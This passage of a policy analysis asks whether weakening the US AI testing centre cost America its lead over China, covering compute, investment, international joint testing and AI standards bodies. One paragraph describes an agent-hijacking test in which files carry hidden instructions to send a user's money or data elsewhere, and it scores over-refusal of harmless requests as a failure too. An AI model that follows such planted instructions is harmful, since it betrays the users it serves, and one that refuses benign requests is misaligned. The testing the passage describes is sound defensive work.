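A small office can still matter if it changes an important decision. One warning about a stolen model or hidden backdoor could be worth far more than $10 million. But the centre would need to have made that kind of difference repeatedly to explain a lead that has lasted since 2023, and other causes explain the lead much better.

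The largest of these is probably computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. One large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but doesn't have enough advanced chips to take full advantage of it.

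Chinese developers had been getting around the shortage by renting chips in other Asian countries. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in 2026, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. If the lead grew in autumn 2026, these measures are much more likely causes than anything that happened at the centre, which is the Commerce Department's testing office.

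The US also leads in private AI investment. It attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-backed funding. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. Salaries at Chinese developers are about an eighth of those at the leading American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

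### Why customers choose a Chinese model

Supporters argued in 2024 that government testing would make customers trust AI and therefore buy more of it. This would keep America ahead commercially only if test results influenced which models people choose. Recent reporting suggests that price, control and reliable access matter a great deal in that choice.

GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much to run as the leading closed American models, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). By early July it ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Customers can also run open-weight models on their own computers and adapt them, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* described as attractive to firms trying to cut AI costs. In *China's Open-Weight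 Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

The US government gave customers another reason to look elsewhere when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. Brian Tse, who runs an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Geo News that developers increasingly saw "significant risk" in relying only on American models they access over the internet. A favourable report from the centre would not remove this risk, because customers worry that officials might cut off even a good model.

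The withdrawal also made the Chinese model look better than it was. David Sacks said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, but his comparison excluded Fable, the best American model, which the government had just taken off the market.

Trust affects some purchases. Geo News reported that concerns about data security have limited American companies' use of Chinese models, particularly in banking and cybersecurity. The centre's security tests could help a bank that wants to build agents, because a hijacked agent could leak passwords. But a bank worried about sending customers' data to China could avoid this by running the model itself, whatever the centre found.

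Political censorship in Chinese models may also bother customers less than American officials expect, since a company in Mexico, for example, might never notice it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

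Download data don't show a general move away from American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had in its own. Customers apparently judge models individually rather than simply preferring one country.

Downloads are also a poor measure of sales. Someone can download a model and never use it, or use one download to serve a million people without paying the developer. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Investors expect much more, judging by the rise in the company's market value from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. China could therefore gain a large share of AI users long before its companies earn as much as American ones.

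The centre's assessments may arrive too late to influence early customers. When the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, the model had already been popular with developers for weeks. Large companies buy more slowly, so the assessment could still have affected their decisions.

### Finding out whether tests change sales

Researchers could learn more from the centre's published evaluations by tracking weekly use of a Chinese model before and after its assessment came out, and comparing it with use of a similar model that the centre did not assess. If an unfavourable security report mattered, use of the assessed model should fall or grow more slowly, especially among banks. The comparison is difficult because the centre picks the most capable models, which attract attention for other reasons.

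An experiment with real buyers would avoid this. Researchers could show purchasing managers in several countries the same American, Chinese and domestic models, with the same prices and abilities. Some managers would also see a security report from the US centre, the UK institute or a private company, chosen at random. If the US centre's report swayed buyers in Ohio but not in Indonesia, the centre could help sales at home while doing little for American influence abroad.

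The effect on the technical lead is harder to test, because nobody can randomly assign countries to have a testing centre. Developers could at least record which weaknesses the centre found that they had missed, and how long the fixes took. An evaluator independent of both governments could also give each new American and Chinese model the same private tests, replacing tasks once most models could solve them. After several years, the results would show whether the gap between the two countries' models changed when the centre's work did, though chip rules and new investment would also affect that gap.

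## Has influence over international standards and testing moved abroad?

The July 2024 letter warned that other countries would take the lead on metrics, definitions, standards and testbeds for AI. This is the supporters' most specific prediction, and it has partly come true. The US chaired the International Network of government testing bodies when it opened in November 2024, and Britain now coordinates it. Formal standards have changed much less, and American companies still set many of the practices that other developers follow.

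### The International Network since 2024

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced plans for a network of testing bodies, and her department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November. The mission statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The membership is still the same and does not include China or India.

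American involvement soon shrank. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept the office that had launched the Network away from the Paris summit. That December, after talks in San Diego, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name probably suited the administration, because the US centre had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

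A coordinator can shape what the other members work on, but it cannot give them orders. It is hard to tell how much the US still contributes. The British accounts of the San Diego meeting and a summer 2026 meeting in Seoul list the US as a member but do not record whether its staff attended.

The Seoul meeting also provides the best evidence that American influence has survived. It coincided with the Network's first best-practice guide for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and get a model to perform as well as it can. Without that last step, two institutes could disagree about the same model's ability, because it might solve 40% of a set of tasks in one attempt and 60% with better tools. Britain coordinated the work, but according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds most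 notably on NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's own draft guide to benchmark testing.

Members also published essays on questions the Network had left open. AISI lists three, none of them from the US. Singapore's is on testing whole systems, Canada's is on what evaluators should disclose, and France's is on what to prioritise when resources are short.

### Three joint tests

The Network's joint tests show a clearer decline. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) documents what each member did in all three tests, based on the published records.

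| Test | Leaders | American role | Subject | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader; ran a test in 14 languages | One Meta model on three benchmarks | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | Safety in ten languages; cybersecurity | Automated scorer disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six languages |
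| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | None recorded | Agents: fraud, leaks and cybersecurity | Automated scorers disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time |

The American role in the second test was so small that the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not name the US among the participants. Trump had been in office for only three weeks when the department published it, so some of the work probably took place under Biden. The members may also have already agreed to take turns as leader. These explanations fit the third test less well, since the US took no part in it.

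Leading a test brings influence. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which had 158 tasks for agents, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, a user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction and failed if it followed that instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

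Marking down an agent for being too cautious is a judgement about what safety means, and there is no record that American officials helped make it. Singapore ran these tests on its Moonshot platform, wrote the instructions for the human reviewers and led the analysis. Britain led the cybersecurity part. Still, American researchers had created several of the task sets, including InjecAgent from the University of Illinois.

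Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and controlling it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test and supplied the Kiswahili translation, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. The automated scorers did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada is wealthy but did not run models in either of the later tests, so a lack of money does not fully explain who controls the tests. The records cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role.

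Singapore and Britain led all three tests, so they did not take over a job the US had been doing alone. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth test. But the US centre tested Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July 2026, which suggests it now prefers to work with one trusted partner rather than with nine.

### How ISO and IEC write an AI standard

The Network shares methods, but formal standards mostly come from older organisations. The two most important for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies. A joint committee called SC 42 has written their AI standards since 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, casts the US vote and runs the committee's secretariat. NIST staff can take part as experts, but neither NIST nor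 the centre controls the US vote.

A standard usually takes about three years:

1. A national body proposes a topic. In a committee as large as SC 42, the proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five must promise experts.
2. A working group writes the text. Many of its experts work for companies.
3. The countries on the committee comment on drafts, and the working group revises them.
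4. National bodies vote on a nearly final text. It needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

The two conditions in the final vote make a standard harder to pass than either would alone. If the only votes come from 30 participating countries, 20 in favour are not enough, because the other ten are a third of the total. The text needs at least 23. Eight countries can therefore block a standard by voting against it, and neither the US nor China can force one through.

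Most of the influence over a standard comes from writing the draft, since others usually amend it instead of starting again. In SC 42's early years, the leaders of its first five working groups came from Canada, the US, Ireland, Japan and China. The American was Wo Chang of NIST, who led the group on data. The US loses some expertise in these groups if the centre is weakened, but it could lose more from the proposed 14% cut to NIST's laboratories.

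The committee's work also overlaps little with the centre's. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies. The standard contains no test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and producing one could take three years.

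### European standards and the cost to an exporter

Europe has its own AI standards committee, JTC 21, which is part of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and has a Danish secretariat. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

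European national standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, so the US has no vote. American companies can still send staff from their European subsidiaries to the national committees. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that just over half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies, including Microsoft and Google. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. It drafted a quality management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 did not cover everything the AI Act requires, and opened the draft for public comment that autumn.

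Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. It makes $1 million a year from European customers and already follows an international standard. Complying with the European standard might cost $50,000 in extra paperwork if that standard accepts the same records and tests, but $600,000 in the first year if it requires different records and new tests.

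A start-up with the same product and $300,000 in European profit would lose $300,000 in that first year under the stricter text, so it might stay out of Europe. A European rival whose engineers helped write the draft could have built the right records into its product from the start. But the larger company would finish the first year $100,000 better off than with no standard if certification won it new customers worth $700,000 a year.

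An exporter needs the standard to match the way it already works, and the nationality of whoever writes it matters only as far as it affects that. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so American exporters have good reason to care about ISO even if they never sell to a government.

### China's part

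China's national standards body is a government agency, and a state institute organises much of the country's work on AI standards. Chinese officials have treated standards as industrial policy for years. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and a Chinese expert led its working group on computing methods.

But nationality can be a poor guide to influence. In *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks pointed out that the committee's first chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei. Under ISO rules the secretariat nominates the chair, so he got the job through the American standards body. His post could therefore be credited to the US or China, depending on whether posts were counted by country or by employer.

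China has also been active at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose main members are governments. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing facial recognition standards there. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, so a standard that American companies ignore can still affect what Kenya or Pakistan buys.

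All of this started before the US centre opened, so the centre's troubles did not cause it. There is also no clear evidence that China's influence over standards has grown faster since 2025. China gained a diplomatic advantage in February 2025 by signing the Paris summit's declaration, which the US and Britain rejected. But the declaration's call for "open, inclusive, transparent" AI, quoted in TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*, did not specify how to test a model.

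The Trump administration has begun discussing AI testing with China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to share methods for testing advanced AI and to warn each other of safety problems. An emergency channel discussed in September was not yet working. If these talks succeed, China will gain some influence over testing at Washington's invitation. A stronger US centre would have made the American side better prepared.

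### Influence without a formal standard

In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations. An evaluator gives it a set of tasks, a method for the model to use and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, can run an agent inside an isolated environment, and records each step. The evaluator can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer with few changes.

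METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, has adopted Inspect, and the US centre has adopted it to some extent. In January 2025 the centre published a version of AgentDojo, a set of tests for agent hijacking, that it had adapted to work with the British software. This gives Britain some influence, which began before Trump had weakened the US centre. But that influence is limited. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so Britain cannot take Inspect away, and using it does not oblige Americans to test for the risks that worry British ministers most.

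The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It calls for developers to assess severe risks, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

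Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets the Act's binding obligations. The code is the best example of a foreign government shaping what American developers do. Yet the EU passed the Act in 2024, when the US institute was at its strongest, so a strong American centre would not have prevented it. American ideas also shaped the code, which relies on safety frameworks of the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written for themselves.

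Companies have had even more influence over standards for AI agents. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside data and tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, without a vote by any national body, while an ISO committee would probably not have got past a first draft in that time.

The US centre has tried to build on this with the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the initiative as a way to keep agents secure and able to work together while "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory work on it with the National Science Foundation. They plan to help industry write standards and keep American leadership in international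 bodies, support open protocols, and research agents' security and identity.

Identity is a good example of why AI agents need shared international standards. If an agent tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline has to know whose agent it is and whether that person agreed to the purchase. An airline that had to support separate American, European and Chinese methods might refuse to deal with agents. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use as a basis for new ones.

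The initiative is sensible, but so far it is better evidence of American intentions than of American influence. Comments were due in March and April, and meetings with industry were planned from April. The White House also removed the centre's director in April. The Network has said that its next best practices will focus particularly on agents, so the two efforts may soon produce competing advice.

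### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded a group of governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies. The declaration stayed open for new signatures, and by the next day the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

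*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US did not sign the call, although Bessent joined the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, while Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

The signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and create a public repository that could include tests and attack methods. The declaration gives the International Network a role in making results comparable, which would make its British coordinator more important.

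Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluations "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agrees to share warnings about serious incidents.

The agreement is weak. A company can decide that an evaluation is not appropriate, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no common risk limits. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain has a more ambitious plan to promote international standards when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in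 2027.

Its main effect on the US may come through the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed September's White House accord, whose six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the Paris group finishes a reporting format first, Anthropic and OpenAI will have a reason to bring it to the American group, to avoid producing two versions of every report. American companies could end up using a format that the US government did not help design.

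### Allies, China or American companies

There is good but narrow evidence that influence has shifted to US allies. Britain coordinates the Network, Singapore and Britain have led its joint testing, and France gathered governments and American companies to discuss common evaluations. Japan also has ambitions in this area. The US could have competed for all of these roles, and it appears to have chosen not to join the third joint test or sign in Paris.

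The United States can still bring allies together when it wants to. Six days after the Paris Call, the State Department announced that nine partners had signed an American declaration on AI supply chains, VOA reported. Five of them, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, also belong to the International Network. The administration seems to care more about who can buy and steal AI technology than about how governments test it.

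The evidence that influence has shifted to China is weak. China is active in the formal standards bodies, but it already was before 2023, and it has no role in the Network that the US helped to found. The July 2024 letter's warning about adversaries now looks mistaken with respect to standards and testing.

American companies largely set practice themselves for agent protocols and partly for safety frameworks, so little may have changed in those areas. They have less control over government testing, where they cannot vouch for their own products, and they do not set European law. OpenAI does not seem to think private practice is enough. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published in September 2026, has a section headed "The United States should lead". The company warned that without American leadership, the country could watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden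 system take hold around it", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single set of rules, and the standards it proposed would not automatically require licences or reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. But its plan would build on existing networks of countries including Britain, Japan, India and France. OpenAI, the largest American AI company to support the 2024 letters, still makes much the same argument as it did then, and now expects to need other countries' institutes to carry out its plan.

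The centre's weakening probably explains some of the shift to allies, because an office without a permanent director or much freedom to publish is poorly placed to lead. It does not explain the AI Act, Inspect or China's work at ISO, which all predate it. Britain might also have become the Network's coordinator under a friendlier American government, because its institute had more staff.

### Evidence that would settle it

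The Network could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing who attends its meetings and who drafts each document. If Americans are still writing large parts of the guidance, Britain's title matters less than it seems. The Network's next joint test will also be informative, especially if the US centre is invited to lead a part and declines.

For formal standards, researchers could list every AI proposal at ISO and IEC since 2018, recording which country made it, who employed the person who led the drafting, and how much of the first draft survived. If the number of successful American AI proposals fell after mid-2025, with no similar fall in other technologies, that would suggest that weakening the centre did some damage. A fall across technologies would point to the wider cuts at NIST or to companies losing interest.

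The most useful evidence would be a yearly record of which benchmarks, software and reporting formats appear in developers' safety documents and government purchasing rules, and which country and organisation created each one. Researchers should count the purchasing rules of countries without a frontier developer, such as Brazil and Indonesia, separately from those of the US and Britain, because countries without one are the most likely to adopt another country's tests.
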